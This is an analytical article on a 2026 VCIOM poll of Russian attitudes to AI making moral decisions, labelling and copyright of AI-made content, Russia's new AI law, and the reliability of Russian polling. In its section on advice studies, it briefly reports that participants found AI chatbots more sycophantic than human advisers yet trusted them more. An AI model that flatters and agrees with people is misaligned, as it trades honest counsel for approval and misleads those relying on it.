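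Philosophers have not settled whether a machine could do better. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher James Moor, who calls how much ethical knowledge robots can acquire an "open and empirical question". The paper adds that we do not yet know whether AI can acquire moral behaviour or even agency. VCIOM's respondents had to answer in one phone call, and the press reports do not suggest that interviewers told them which meaning to use.

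### Able and allowed

Vedomosti turned the forecast into a statement about trust with its headline that 34% of Russians "will not be able to trust" AI with moral decisions. Kozlova made a similar move, introducing the results with the remark that most Russians are not yet ready to trust algorithms with important decisions. Whether AI is able to decide and whether it should be allowed to are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers make sense:

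| | AI may decide | A person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is or will be able** | It judges well, so let it | It may judge well, but someone must answer for the result |
| **AI will never be able** | It has no morals, but it is quick and takes no bribes | It has no morals, so it should not decide |

The bottom-left opinion can make sense. A driver might well prefer a fine from a speed camera to one from a traffic officer who hints at a bribe, without believing that the camera has a sense of justice.

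VCIOM's moral-decision question separates the top row from the bottom one. It cannot separate the two columns, so the 34% may include both drivers who like speed cameras and people who would keep AI out of every court. The columns are closer to the subject of the adviser question, in which 82% wanted a person to make the decision. VCIOM's summary and the press reports give only the totals for each question, without showing how the same people answered both. The totals still set some limits:

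- At least 16% both think AI will never be able to make moral decisions and want a person to decide (82 + 34 − 100).
- At least 7% think AI is able now or will be within five years, and still want a person to decide (82 + 25 − 100).
- At least 48% want a person to decide without saying that AI will never be able to (82 − 34).

Nearly half of all adults, at a minimum, want a person to make the decision for some reason other than believing that AI can never decide morally. Many may think AI is not good enough yet, and might change their minds if it improved. Better technology is less likely to persuade the 7%, though some of them could also accept AI's decisions once the five years have passed.

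Kozlova reports that the adviser question covered only matters of life and health. If so, these limits apply only to those matters, and people might want a doctor to decide about surgery but still let AI settle a moral question in which nobody's life is at risk.

HSE's 2021 survey, in which 85% of respondents wanted a person to have the final say, was also about whether AI should be allowed to decide, not whether it could. The 85% is therefore not comparable with VCIOM's 34%, and the difference doesn't show that Russians have become far less sceptical. In the HSE survey, young people and people with high incomes were more inclined to prefer the technology.

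### Do eight in ten think AI cannot act ethically?

VCIOM expert Oleg Mavrin told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that eight in ten people do not believe algorithms can act according to ethical norms. None of the published shares for the moral-decision question is close to 80%. The "never" group is 34%, or 53% with the 19% who expect AI to make moral decisions within five years and so must think it cannot yet. Counting everyone except the 6% who think it already can gives 94%, but that includes people with no opinion.

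Mavrin's figure could still be right if he meant AI as it is today. It would require about 27 of the missing 41 points to belong to people who named a later date:

34% + 19% + 27% = 80%

The remaining 14% would then have had no opinion, which is a believable share for such a difficult question. In that case, however, the share who think AI is able now or will be at some point is

6% + 19% + 27% = 52%

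If the assumption needed to defend Mavrin's figure holds, a small majority expect AI to make moral decisions sooner or later. The public would then look much less sceptical than the figure alone suggests.

VCIOM's expert may instead have been thinking of the 82% from the adviser question. Those respondents said who should decide, and some of them may think AI could act ethically if allowed to. This explanation is simpler because it requires no guess about the missing answers, but it would mean that the expert confused what AI can do with what it should be allowed to do.

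### Responsibility

Mavrin's argument is more convincing than his figure. He says neural networks almost always outperform people at narrow tasks with clear rules, but lack an inner criterion of truth and cannot bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. He adds that much of today's models' reliability comes from outside checks and human control.

The point about responsibility would hold even if AI decided as well as the best human judge. A judge who sends an innocent person to prison has to give reasons, may face an appeal and can lose the job. A court has no punishment that would matter to a program. For this reason, someone could think AI is able to make moral decisions but should not be allowed to, which is the top-right opinion in the table above. The same point may lead some people to answer "never", if they think only someone who can be held responsible for a decision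 can make a moral one.

One reply is that the law can hold someone else responsible, such as the developer or the hospital using the program, much as it holds a carmaker responsible for faulty brakes. That would settle who pays, but the injured person would still have no decision-maker who can admit to having done wrong, and people differ on how much that matters.

AI's lack of an "inner criterion of truth" is a weaker objection. Human experts also depend on outside checks, including second opinions and appeal courts. Mavrin's remarks about reliability concern current models, so they support "not yet" better than "never".

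#### How people assign responsibility to AI

An experiment in Russia suggests that people do hold AI responsible to some degree. *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones* (Zernova and Rodionova, 2025), published in VCIOM's journal, reports an online survey in which 1,103 people judged vignettes, which are short descriptions of situations. The researchers varied the two countries involved, the type of operation and who or what carried it out, to see which of these details changed people's judgements.

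Participants rated human actors highest on both responsibility and agency, which roughly means the capacity to act on one's own. They rated drones with AI higher on both than remotely piloted drones, probably because a remotely piloted drone has a pilot who is obvious to blame, while a drone with AI appears to choose for itself. People who trusted drones, viewed them positively or thought of them in human terms also tended to give higher ratings for agency and responsibility.

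These results only partly fit Mavrin's argument. Participants held people more responsible than machines, but they assigned machines some responsibility too. They also attributed more agency to their own country's side, so their ratings depended partly on things unrelated to the machine. And calling a drone responsible for an attack is easier than explaining how anyone could hold it to account.

When AI only gives advice, the person who follows it remains responsible. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) tested how people judge someone who behaves selfishly after taking advice. Decision-makers chose between selfish and considerate behaviour in an investment task. Some first read advice from a person or an AI system recommending one or the other, and some had no advice. Other participants, the evaluators, learned what each decision-maker had done, which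 behaviour any advice had recommended, and whether it came from a person or an AI, but did not see its text. Each evaluator made ten punishment decisions, one for every combination of advice and behaviour.

Evaluators punished selfish behaviour more leniently if the advice had been selfish, and more harshly if it had been considerate. The punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from AI or a person. But evaluators considered selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed AI than when they had followed a person. This suggests that following an AI's advice reduces a person's blame less than following a human's advice, as one would expect if people think a machine is less able to bear blame.

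### Why people object to machines making moral decisions

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray examined this objection in their 2018 paper *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Across nine studies, they found that people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they saw machines as unable to fully think or feel. The aversion remained even when the machine's decision turned out well, so fear of bad results does not fully explain it.

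Bigman and Gray also tried to make such machines more acceptable by limiting them to giving advice or by making them seem more capable of feeling or more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to remove. The preference for an adviser in VCIOM's survey is therefore not unique to Russia or to the period since chatbots became common.

If people judge a machine by the mind they see in it, superficial features may change their opinion. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that people's willingness to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations depends on how intelligent it seems, which its voice can affect. Since a pleasant voice doesn't make a recommendation any better, people could come to accept AI's moral judgement even if it hasn't improved, or keep rejecting it even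 if it has improved a lot.

### How people rate advice from AI

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people or by OpenAI's GPT-4, without telling them which. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every count, including trustworthiness. When later asked to guess the source, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers struck them as better.

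The more recent *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared human and AI advice on a related subject, well-being. Expert raters judged 200 replies to 50 real requests for advice. Some replies came from human commenters online and the others from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. In more than 1,200 evaluations, the raters scored the AI replies higher on every dimension. They often recognised these replies as AI, though they also suspected that about one in five of the human comments came from AI. Recognising a reply as AI did not make them like it less, and their own earlier use of such models had little influence on their scores.

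Experts are stronger competition than online commenters, however. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on 9 of 10 dimensions. The order stayed the same without labels, because participants could tell expert advice from AI advice by the writing. Financial advice is not moral advice, and the two studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest caution about any claim that AI gives better advice than "people", because the answer depends heavily on which people are meant.

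*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a real moral choice. Participants had to decide about a donation, with real financial consequences. Some first discussed it with an AI chatbot, some with another person, and some with nobody. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. In the chat records, the chatbots also shared more facts and more often stated an opinion and justified a recommendation.

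Still, donations did not differ between the three groups. People can evidently admire an adviser's reasoning without changing what they do. Participants also found the chatbots more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree, yet trusted them more.

### General opinions and actual answers

People in the experiments had particular pieces of advice to examine, but a respondent who hears the word "AI" over the telephone may imagine a chatbot, a robot from a film or a program that rejected their loan application. Someone could sincerely tell VCIOM that AI will never make moral decisions and, a week later, find a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with a sister more thoughtful than anything their friends had said.

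Labels are part of the reason for this gap. In an experiment on how readers judge faulty arguments, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared comments that carried different statements about who had written them:

| Stated source | Trust | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.69 | 3.91 |
| Human and AI | 3.39 | 3.63 |
| AI and human | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| AI | 2.93 | 3.15 |
| None | 2.83 | 3.11 |

The AI label did not lower trust compared with no label; the 0.10-point difference could be due to chance. A human label raised trust by 0.86 points. Readers seem to have trusted people more rather than AI less, unless they already assumed that unlabelled comments came from AI. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* finds that both the quality of the advice and the disclosure of its source matter, but VCIOM's respondents had only the label to judge by.

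None of these experiments shows that the 34% are mistaken. Advising is different from deciding, since a person who likes a chatbot's suggestion can still reject it, as the donors in the study by Maier and colleagues could. A high rating does not establish that advice is morally good, especially when people also find the adviser sycophantic. To test whether AI decides in line with moral norms, researchers would first have to agree on the norms, and even specialists disagree about them, which was the problem with MedEthEx.

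The experiments are better evidence of what AI can do today than of what it will never do. If making a moral decision means giving advice that people find thoughtful and fair, the blind comparisons suggest that more than 6% of Russians might say AI can do this after reading some examples, though even this is a guess because the comparisons mostly involved other populations. If making a moral decision requires a conscience or the ability to answer for the consequences, better advice would give the 34% who say AI will never do it no reason to change their forecast.

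## What rules do Russians want for AI-made content, and does the law provide them?

Most Russians think AI-made content should carry a label, but the AI law that President Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July 2026 makes labels optional. Russians are divided on copyright, and the law doesn't settle who owns what AI makes. VCIOM asked about both on 3 July, before the law was signed, so the answers reflect general preferences rather than opinions of the law.

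### What should carry a label?

In the ethics survey, 77% considered labels necessary, up from 73% in 2024 and 69% in 2023. The rise is probably too large to be due to chance. VCIOM itself labeled the illustration on its release as made with AI.

The 77% figure covers "products, images and decisions" together, so it is hard to apply to any one of them. Some respondents may have said yes only if they wanted labels on all three. If everyone did, support for labelling each would be at least 77%. Others may have said yes because one of the three worried them, perhaps fake pictures. If everyone did that, support for each would be at most 77%, and possibly much lower for some.

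Labels also serve different purposes on videos and automated decisions. Viewers of a labelled video learn that the event may never have happened, while a rejected loan applicant learns that a program made the decision, which helps mainly if they can then ask a person to review it. Text is the hardest case, and VCIOM's summary doesn't mention it, though respondents may have counted it among the "products". A labelling duty would need a dividing line somewhere between having a chatbot correct the commas in a letter and having it write the whole letter.

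Even the translation "decisions" is uncertain, because the Russian word, *resheniya*, also means "solutions". VCIOM writes of *resheniya* "created" with AI, whereas Russians normally "take" a decision, so some respondents may have pictured a design or a piece of software rather than a decision such as refusing a loan.

The 77% who favour labels don't necessarily want the law to require them. RIA Novosti first reports that people consider labels "necessary" and then that they consider them "obligatory", which is closer to legal language. Someone may think labels are necessary, as naming one's sources is, without wanting the state to fine people who leave them out. The published results also don't show whether respondents thought the developer, the user or the website should add the label.

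### Who should own what AI makes?

The copyright answers would have very different consequences:

| Who should hold the rights? | Share of adults | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% | Anyone could copy an AI-made picture or song without asking or paying |
| The user | 22% | The person who gave the instructions could sell the result and sue people who copied it |
| The developer | 19% | A company such as Yandex or Sber would own the result, and users would need its permission |
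| Not reported | 18% | |

The most popular answer, at 41%, is that nobody should own AI-made works, but another 41% want either the user or the developer to own them. The remaining 18%, whose answers are missing, could put either view ahead unless most of them had no opinion.

If a café owner asks a chatbot to draw a poster, the first answer would let the café across the street print the same drawing. Under the second, the owner could stop the other café. Under the third, only the developer could, and it might prefer to license the drawing to both cafés.

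None of the reported answers depends on how much a person contributed. An illustrator may spend a week reworking a generated image, while someone else types a six-word prompt and accepts the first result. Under Russia's Civil Code, the author of a result is the citizen whose creative work produced it. The illustrator therefore has a good claim to at least her own contribution, while the picture made from six words may have no author at all. Whether respondents chose "the user" or "nobody" may have depended on which case they had in mind.

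### How the bill changed

Karpenko accurately describes the government's bill as moving from strict oversight towards stimulating the industry. The first draft appeared on 18 March 2026 and, according to the law firm BGP Litigation's *AI law in Russia* (2026), covered the full cycle of developing, introducing and using AI systems. The draft's title referred to "state regulation", while the later bill's title refers to "supporting the development" of AI.

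A presidential advisory council on civil law had objected that parts of the first version contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The drafters then removed a ban on cross-border AI services, the category of "trusted" models, and the provisions on liability and on copyright in AI-made works. They also made labelling optional instead of mandatory.

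| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 March 2026 | First draft appears |
| 22 June | A government commission takes up the redrafted bill |
| 25 June | The bill reaches the State Duma, the lower house of parliament |
| **3 July** | **VCIOM conducts the ethics survey** |
| 8 July | The Duma passes the bill |
| 17 July | The Federation Council, the upper house, approves it |
| 26 July | Putin signs it |
| **27 July** | **VCIOM publishes the ethics survey** |
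| 1 September | General provisions take effect |
| 1 March 2027 | Rules on labels, rights notices and training take effect |

The redrafted bill had dropped compulsory labels before VCIOM asked its question. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) described the change in June, and on 4 July, the day after the interviews, the radio station Business FM reported in *Labelling of AI content in Russia will be voluntary* (2026) that the final version kept labelling optional. Few respondents are likely to have followed these changes. Parliament finished with the bill ten days before VCIOM published its results, so their publication cannot have influenced the votes.

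The AI bill moved through parliament quickly, passing the Duma in 13 days and becoming law in 31. In *A law for the neural network* (Bobrov, 2026), an article for Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Valentin Malykh of the technology company MWS AI says that bills in the previous Duma took about half a year on average from introduction to adoption.

### What the law requires

Federal Law No. 243-FZ applies to "large foundation models", general-purpose AI models that can serve as a basis for other software. A model must have at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and suit many different tasks, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) by the law firm Pepeliaev Group. Another law firm, Firm.One, gives YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. Denuo points out that the law does not cover narrower programs, such as a website's recommendation system.

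**Labels.** Someone who uses such a model to make audio or visual material has the right to attach a notice that AI was involved. The model's owner must make this technically possible, and so must websites and apps where people publish content, if more than 500,000 Russian users visit them a day. The user and the provider of the model agree on the form of the notice, so labels may differ between services. Websites don't have to look for unlabelled AI content themselves, as the media specialist Ekaterina Dashevskaya told Izvestia for *A button for the neural network* (2026). They may require labels in their terms of use, but Denuo treats that as a private matter between a site and its users.

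The law requires providers to tell users who owns the rights to what they make with a model, and on what terms they may use and keep it. But it doesn't determine who owns those rights, which was VCIOM's question, so two services could give different answers. A provider's notice also cannot by itself create a copyright that the Civil Code doesn't recognise.

The law is more definite about whether developers may train AI on other people's works, a question missing from the published poll results. From March 2027, they may do so without the copyright holder's consent if the model has one of two new official statuses, "sovereign" or "national". The developer must have obtained a copy lawfully, or the work must be publicly available without technical barriers such as a paywall. Denuo expects this use to be free of charge. Developers could therefore train such a model on a novelist's books without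 paying her. It remains unclear whether anyone would own the stories the model generates.

**Liability.** The law firm SL Legal notes in *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) that companies and others covered by the law are liable for breaking it, but that the authorities have not yet set specific penalties. The law also no longer specifies in detail who must pay when AI causes harm. The entrepreneur Denis Astafyev told Bobrov that this is difficult to decide because one company may build a model, another may adapt it and a customer may act on its answer, and the mistake can arise at any of these stages.

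Reports differ on when the main part of the law takes effect. Bobrov gives 1 September 2026, while Parlamentskaya Gazeta, parliament's newspaper, gives 1 March 2027. The dates differ because, according to SL Legal's breakdown, the organisational provisions came first and the rules ordinary users will notice come in March.

Some coverage made the law sound stricter than it is. Stoforandova (2026), in *Putin approves basic law on the development of artificial intelligence in Russia*, a report for the television channel Pyaty Kanal, writes that the law introduces strict labelling rules, but later correctly explains that large sites must let users add labels. She also says the law covers text, whereas the law firms mention only audio and visual material.

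### The law and the survey compared

| Subject | Ethics survey | Law No. 243-FZ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 77% think them necessary | Users may label audio and visual material |
| Copyright | 41% nobody, 22% user, 19% developer | Providers must tell users who owns the rights |
| Areas of use | 67% want AI only in some areas | The government may reserve some areas for Russian models |
| Adviser role | 82% want a person to decide | No general rule in the law firms' summaries |
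| Moral norms | 34% think AI will never be able to follow them in its decisions | Sovereign and national models must conform to "traditional values" |

The gap between what Russians want and what the law provides is widest on labels. The law lets users decide whether to label content, and people with something to hide have little reason to do so. It also doesn't cover automated decisions, which respondents may have had in mind when they answered VCIOM's question. A bank's credit-scoring program probably wouldn't count as a large foundation model, and even if it did, the label is only for audio and visual material.

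Respondents said whether AI should be used in all areas, while the law lets the government decide in which areas only sovereign or national models may operate. The government could use this power to make a hospital replace a foreign model with a Russian one, but not to ban AI there. Organisations that already use other models by 1 March 2027 can generally keep them until September 2032 if the data stay in Russia.

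The values requirement also has little to do with the moral-decision question. To obtain sovereign or national status, a model must pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure the government has not yet set. Such a check might test whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers on family or patriotism, but a model could pass it and still handle a dispute between two neighbours badly.

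The law leaves out copyright ownership, so it neither follows nor contradicts the view of the largest group of respondents. Denuo's account suggests that lawmakers omitted ownership because of the legal objections to the first draft, and there is no sign that public opinion played a part.

### Attempts to make labels compulsory

In June 2026, the Duma had rejected a separate bill requiring a "Made by AI" mark because deputies thought it too hard to carry out, according to the trade publication Sostav's *State Duma rejects bill on mandatory labelling of AI content* (2026). Within a month of the signing, four deputies introduced a new labelling bill covering content that foundation AI models create or alter, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Proposal to label content created by foundation AI models* (2026).

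A working group of the presidential council that had criticised the first draft also prepared amendments to the AI law and the Civil Code. The technology news site CNews reports in *Russian users will have to label materials created by neural networks* (2026) that the amendments would require users to label AI-made images, audio and video in a format set by the state. The article describes a proposal, although its headline presents the duty as certain. In late October the plan was still for voluntary labelling, and the broadcaster RT quoted Anton Nemkin, a senior Duma deputy, on the duty of large sites to make labelling possible from March.

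A compulsory label would come closer to what the 77% seem to want, but only if people obeyed the rule. Experts cited by CNews doubt that it would work against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). A fraudster who imitates a minister's voice will not label the recording. Because honest users would label theirs, the public might take unlabelled fakes for genuine recordings. Supporters could reply that a duty to label at least gives sites a reason to remove unlabelled fakes and courts a reason to punish their makers. The duty needs a penalty for that, and the working group's draft does not yet contain one.

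These proposals came about three weeks after VCIOM published its results, but the poll may not have prompted them. The government's first draft and the bill that the Duma rejected in June had already included compulsory labels.

Another draft law, published by experts in October, addresses the survey's adviser question more directly. Bobrov reports that it would require human review of significant decisions and let people refuse to deal with a neural network in certain cases. It would also divide responsibility for AI's mistakes and set up a register of "trusted" systems, similar to an idea the government had dropped. The 82% wanted a person to make the decision, but under the draft, AI could decide first and a person might only review the case afterwards.

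## How far can VCIOM's figures be trusted?

VCIOM's figures are reliable enough to show which views about AI are common in Russia and which are rare, but not to confirm differences of a few percentage points. VCIOM picks telephone numbers at random, and the resulting chance error is small. Larger errors can come from the many people who don't take part and from the wording of the questions. Fear of giving the wrong answer, a serious concern in Russian polls about the war in Ukraine, is probably a minor problem in polls about AI.

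### How VCIOM finds respondents

VCIOM-Sputnik, the daily telephone poll behind the ethics survey, calls random numbers. Pollsters who use this method generate numbers within the ranges that the digital ministry has assigned to telephone companies, according to Zvonovsky and Khodykin's *Problem of Response Rates in Surveys on the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict* (2024), a study in VCIOM's journal. They can therefore reach people who aren't listed in any directory, but they also dial numbers that nobody uses. In January 2022, VCIOM dialled an average of 95,499 numbers a day to get 1,609 interviews, or 59 numbers per interview, which fell to 50 by December.

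VCIOM's *All Russian research Sputnik* says the poll covers at least 80 regions. The poll is an "omnibus", meaning that one questionnaire mixes unrelated topics, from politics to marketing. This helps with a subject like AI because people are unlikely to agree to the interview or refuse it because of a few questions about chatbots. But earlier questions can influence later answers. For example, someone who has just answered questions about telephone fraud may be warier of AI than usual.

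Even random calls produce a somewhat lopsided sample. In the VCIOM polls that Zvonovsky and Khodykin examined, from February 2022 to April 2023, men made up 52% of respondents but only about 45% of adults. People aged 18 to 29 made up 12% of respondents and 16% of adults. VCIOM corrects such imbalances by weighting, which costs some precision. To find the cost of correcting for sex, square each sex's share of the population, divide by its share of the sample and add the results:

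0.45²/0.52 + 0.55²/0.48 = 1.02

The weighted sample is then as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,570 people (1,600/1.02). That loss of precision is trivial, but VCIOM also weights for other characteristics and for each person's chance of selection, so the full loss is larger.

People had more opportunities to drop out of the neural-network survey, because VCIOM recruits its online panel by telephone. Suppose 10% of the people VCIOM tries to reach give an interview, a quarter of those join the panel, and half of the members fill in a given questionnaire. Then

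0.10 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.0125

or about one person in 80 takes part. Only the 10% resembles a published rate; the other two shares are invented for illustration. People who are happy to fill in web forms probably also try chatbots sooner than other internet users of the same age, a difference that weighting misses.

### Which changes over time are real?

Support for labels on AI-made content rose from 73% in 2024 to 77% in 2026. The standard error of that difference, or the size of gap that chance typically produces between two such surveys, is

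√(0.73 × 0.27/1600 + 0.77 × 0.23/1600) = 0.0153

or about 1.5 points. The rise is therefore about 2.6 standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference of more than about 2 standard errors only one time in 20, so the rise is probably real.

The calculation assumes 1,600 respondents in 2024 as well as in 2026. No source discussed here confirms the size of the earlier labelling surveys, but 1,600 is a reasonable guess. VCIOM's daily poll produced between 1,607 and 1,609 interviews in each of three months of 2022 for which Zvonovsky and Khodykin give averages, and TASS reports 1,600 for a poll in October 2024. The table applies the same test to other results, assuming that each earlier sample was as large as the one in 2026:

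| Result | Change | Standard error | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels necessary, 2023 to 2026 | 69% to 77% | 1.6 points | 5.1 |
| Labels necessary, 2024 to 2026 | 73% to 77% | 1.5 points | 2.6 |
| AI everywhere, 2023 to 2026 | 18% to 19% | 1.4 points | 0.7 |
| AI nowhere, 2023 to 2026 | 11% to 9% | 1.1 points | 1.9 |
| Used a neural network, over half a year | 73% to 78% | 1.1 points | 4.7 |
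| Weekly use among users, over half a year | 51% to 58% | 1.4 points | 4.9 |

Even if opinion had not changed, support for using AI everywhere would differ by one point or more between polls nearly half the time, purely by chance.

Because the samples are weighted, all these tests overstate the significance of the changes. The rise in support for labels since 2024 would stay above the usual threshold unless weighting cut the effective size of each 1,600-person sample to below about 900. Rounding may also exaggerate that rise. If the unrounded shares were 73.4% and 76.6%, it would be only 3.2 points, or 2.1 standard errors. The 8-point rise since 2023 stays well above the threshold after allowing for both weighting and rounding.

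Pollsters who ask many questions will also find some changes by chance. Among 20 questions on which opinion hasn't moved, one on average will still show a statistically significant change at the 5% level, and journalists are likely to write about that one.

A stable result can also hide a real change. VCIOM's November 2024 survey found trust in AI at 52%, unchanged from 2022. However, TASS reports that distrust had grown by 6 points to 38%, which is 3.6 standard errors if both samples had 1,600 people. Evidently, fewer people were undecided than in 2022.

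### Who refuses to take part?

Most people Russian pollsters try to reach never give an interview. Denis Volkov, director of the Levada Center, puts the response rate for telephone polls at 9–10% in *On the question of the surveys in Russia* (2025). Levada's door-to-door interviewers get answers from 29% of the planned sample. Volkov argues that Russia's telephone rates are in line with those elsewhere and that response did not collapse after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The door-to-door rates he reports for earlier years support the second claim: 20% in 2019, 25% in 2020, 31% in 2021 and 27% in 2022.

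Telephone polls about the war show a less reassuring trend. Zvonovsky and Khodykin calculated the cooperation rate, which is the share of eligible people contacted who completed an interview. In polls by the Social Research Foundation, a Russian research organisation, it was 9.5% in February 2021 and 12.6% in the first days of the invasion. It fell to 4.9% after the mobilisation campaign of autumn 2022, with 8,377 interviews from 171,127 contacts.

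VCIOM's daily poll needed fewer calls per interview as 2022 went on. Because that poll covers many subjects, people may have been avoiding the war as a topic more than they were avoiding pollsters. But Zvonovsky and Khodykin also cite an analysis that found cooperation fell steadily in the part of the poll covering mainly Moscow, St Petersburg and the regions around them.

#### Do refusers think differently?

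A low response rate distorts a result only if the people who take part differ from those who don't. Suppose that 10% respond and 67% of them want limited use of AI, but only 60% of everyone else does. The true share would be

0.10 × 67% + 0.90 × 60% = 60.7%

which is about 6 points below the published figure and well outside the margin of error. For the majority to disappear, support among non-respondents would have to be below about 48%. The 82% who want AI only as an adviser are safer, because support among non-respondents would have to be 36 points lower than among respondents.

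In 2022, the Levada Center re-contacted people it had interviewed in 2021 and found no significant change in their willingness to answer or in their views on key political questions. This is partly reassuring, but research cited by Zvonovsky and Khodykin suggests that Russians were already wary of political polls by 2015–2018, so the most cautious people may have been missing from the 2021 sample too.

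People who hang up partway through a poll offer another clue, because their earlier answers can be compared with those of people who finish. In a September 2022 poll by the Social Research Foundation, interviewers asked first about household finances and the economy, and reached the war around the middle. At the first question on the war, the share of people who had broken off jumped from 18% to 29%. The only significant difference in earlier answers was that more of the people who broke off had been unable to answer. Zvonovsky and Khodykin conclude that people tended to leave because they had no definite view, rather than because they held a particular one.

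If the same applies to AI, VCIOM's polls overstate how many Russians have an opinion about it. People who have never thought about machine ethics would be underrepresented among those who answered the moral-decision question. This is a guess, because people who break off a political interview may differ from those who refuse to start one, and nobody has answers from those who refuse.

### Does state ownership affect the results?

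VCIOM is closer to the government now than it once was. It dates from 1987, and the sociologist Yuri Levada became its director in 1992. In 2003, the government turned it into a joint-stock company wholly owned by the state and appointed a new board that excluded Levada and his colleagues. Officials presented this as an ordinary reorganisation, while Levada's supporters saw an attempt to control polling before the parliamentary election that December. Levada lost his post, and his team left with him to found what became the Levada Center. The authorities later declared the center a "foreign agent", so VCIOM's journal marks the center's name with an asterisk.

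Valery Fedorov has run VCIOM since the split. The Moscow Times' *Half of Russians Can't Tell Fake News, Real News Apart* (2025) calls the pollster state-funded and reports that Fedorov presented its findings at Russia's annual military forum. The speech shows that VCIOM's audience includes officials, though it isn't evidence that anyone altered the data.

An owner can influence which questions a pollster asks and which answers it publishes without inventing any numbers. In May 2019, VCIOM asked people to name politicians they trusted, and only about 32% named Putin. After the Kremlin asked for an explanation, VCIOM published a new question asking directly whether people trusted Putin, and about 72% said they did. Both results may have been accurate, since it is easier to say yes to a name than to think of it. But the timing suggests that official displeasure affected what VCIOM measured.

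On AI, the clearest evidence is against a pro-government bias. The day after Putin signed a law that makes AI labels optional, VCIOM reported that 77% of Russians consider them necessary. A pollster trying to protect the law could have withheld this result. It is harder to judge whether VCIOM's choice of questions favors the government, because the published July results don't include opinions of the government's AI policy.

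#### Can elections check the polls?

Election results offer an imperfect outside check on polling. Volkov defends the polls before the 2011 parliamentary election, when the Levada Center's last published survey put United Russia only 3.5 points above its official result. Polls by Levada, VCIOM and FOM were much further off before Moscow's 2013 mayoral election. Volkov attributes this mainly to voters changing their minds in the last two weeks, and VCIOM's exit poll came closer.

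A poll's agreement with an official election result proves the poll accurate only if the result is honest. After the 2011 election, specialists in electoral statistics, citing their models, told the Levada Center's sociologists that there had been significant fraud. The sociologists replied that state control of television and the weakness of the opposition had shaped both the polls and the vote more than fraud had. The two groups never agreed. Elections also don't test answers to questions about AI, so even a perfect record on elections would be weak evidence that 34% is the right figure for "never".

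### Do Russians hide their opinions from pollsters?

Some Russians probably hide their views from pollsters when the subject is the war. In *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022), Chapkovski and Schaub used a list experiment, which lets people reveal a view without admitting to it. Researchers randomly split a sample in two, then give one half a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the averages are 1.50 and 2.03, the difference of 0.53 means that about 53% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

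Chapkovski and Schaub's research note *Solid support or secret dissent* (2022) draws on an online sample of 3,000 Russians. When asked directly, 68% of respondents said they supported the war, but the list experiment put support at 53%. The 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the results mean that more than a fifth of those who claimed to support the war did not.

Part of the gap may come from the method. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022), in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real*, urge caution about using list experiments to measure popularity in authoritarian countries. One reason is that people may count carelessly when a list is longer. PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, published a test of this with the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear praising or criticising. Respondents saw a list of foreign politicians,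 with or without Castro. Measured this way, support for him was still 9 points lower than when people were asked directly. If the war experiment had the same flaw to the same degree, only about 6 of its 15 points would reflect hidden opinions. This is only a rough estimate, because the flaw may vary from list to list.

In a broader defence, Volkov notes that the share of "don't know" answers has not risen noticeably, as it might if people were dodging questions, and that few people break off Levada's face-to-face interviews. He also argues that people in democracies hide opinions too. Citing the political scientist Timur Kuran, he says that polls measure public opinion, meaning what people are prepared to say openly, and that hidden private opinions cannot be measured.

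The last argument is a significant concession, because polls that capture only what people will say aloud can't show how many disagree in private. A frightened person can also give the approved answer, which would leave the number of "don't knows" unchanged. Volkov's evidence therefore shows that frightened people aren't refusing to answer in large numbers, but not that everyone who answers is sincere.

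#### Does the problem extend to AI?

Fear is much less likely to affect answers about AI than answers about the war. Russia has made it a crime to "discredit" the army, so people may be afraid to answer a stranger's questions about the war over the telephone. No comparable law punishes people for saying that AI should be banned or that chatbots are useless.

The state promotes AI, which could still make some people sound more enthusiastic than they are. If this effect were as large as the full gap in the war experiment, the share of internet users who expect AI to benefit them would fall from 64% to 49%. That is close to a worst case, since answers about AI carry no threat of prosecution and nobody listens in while people fill in an online form. The answers to the ethics survey also don't look like an effort to please the government, since only 19% wanted AI everywhere and most people asked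 for a restriction that the law doesn't impose.

The influence of the media is a more plausible concern. Volkov cites Barbara Geddes and John Zaller's research on Brazil under military rule, which found that government policy was most popular among people who followed the news but had difficulty judging it critically. He argues that most people everywhere take their views on distant subjects from the main media, and that in authoritarian countries those media offer only one view. Someone who has heard on television that AI will make Russia strong may sincerely repeat this to VCIOM. The poll would then be accurate, but the opinion might change quickly if the coverage changed.

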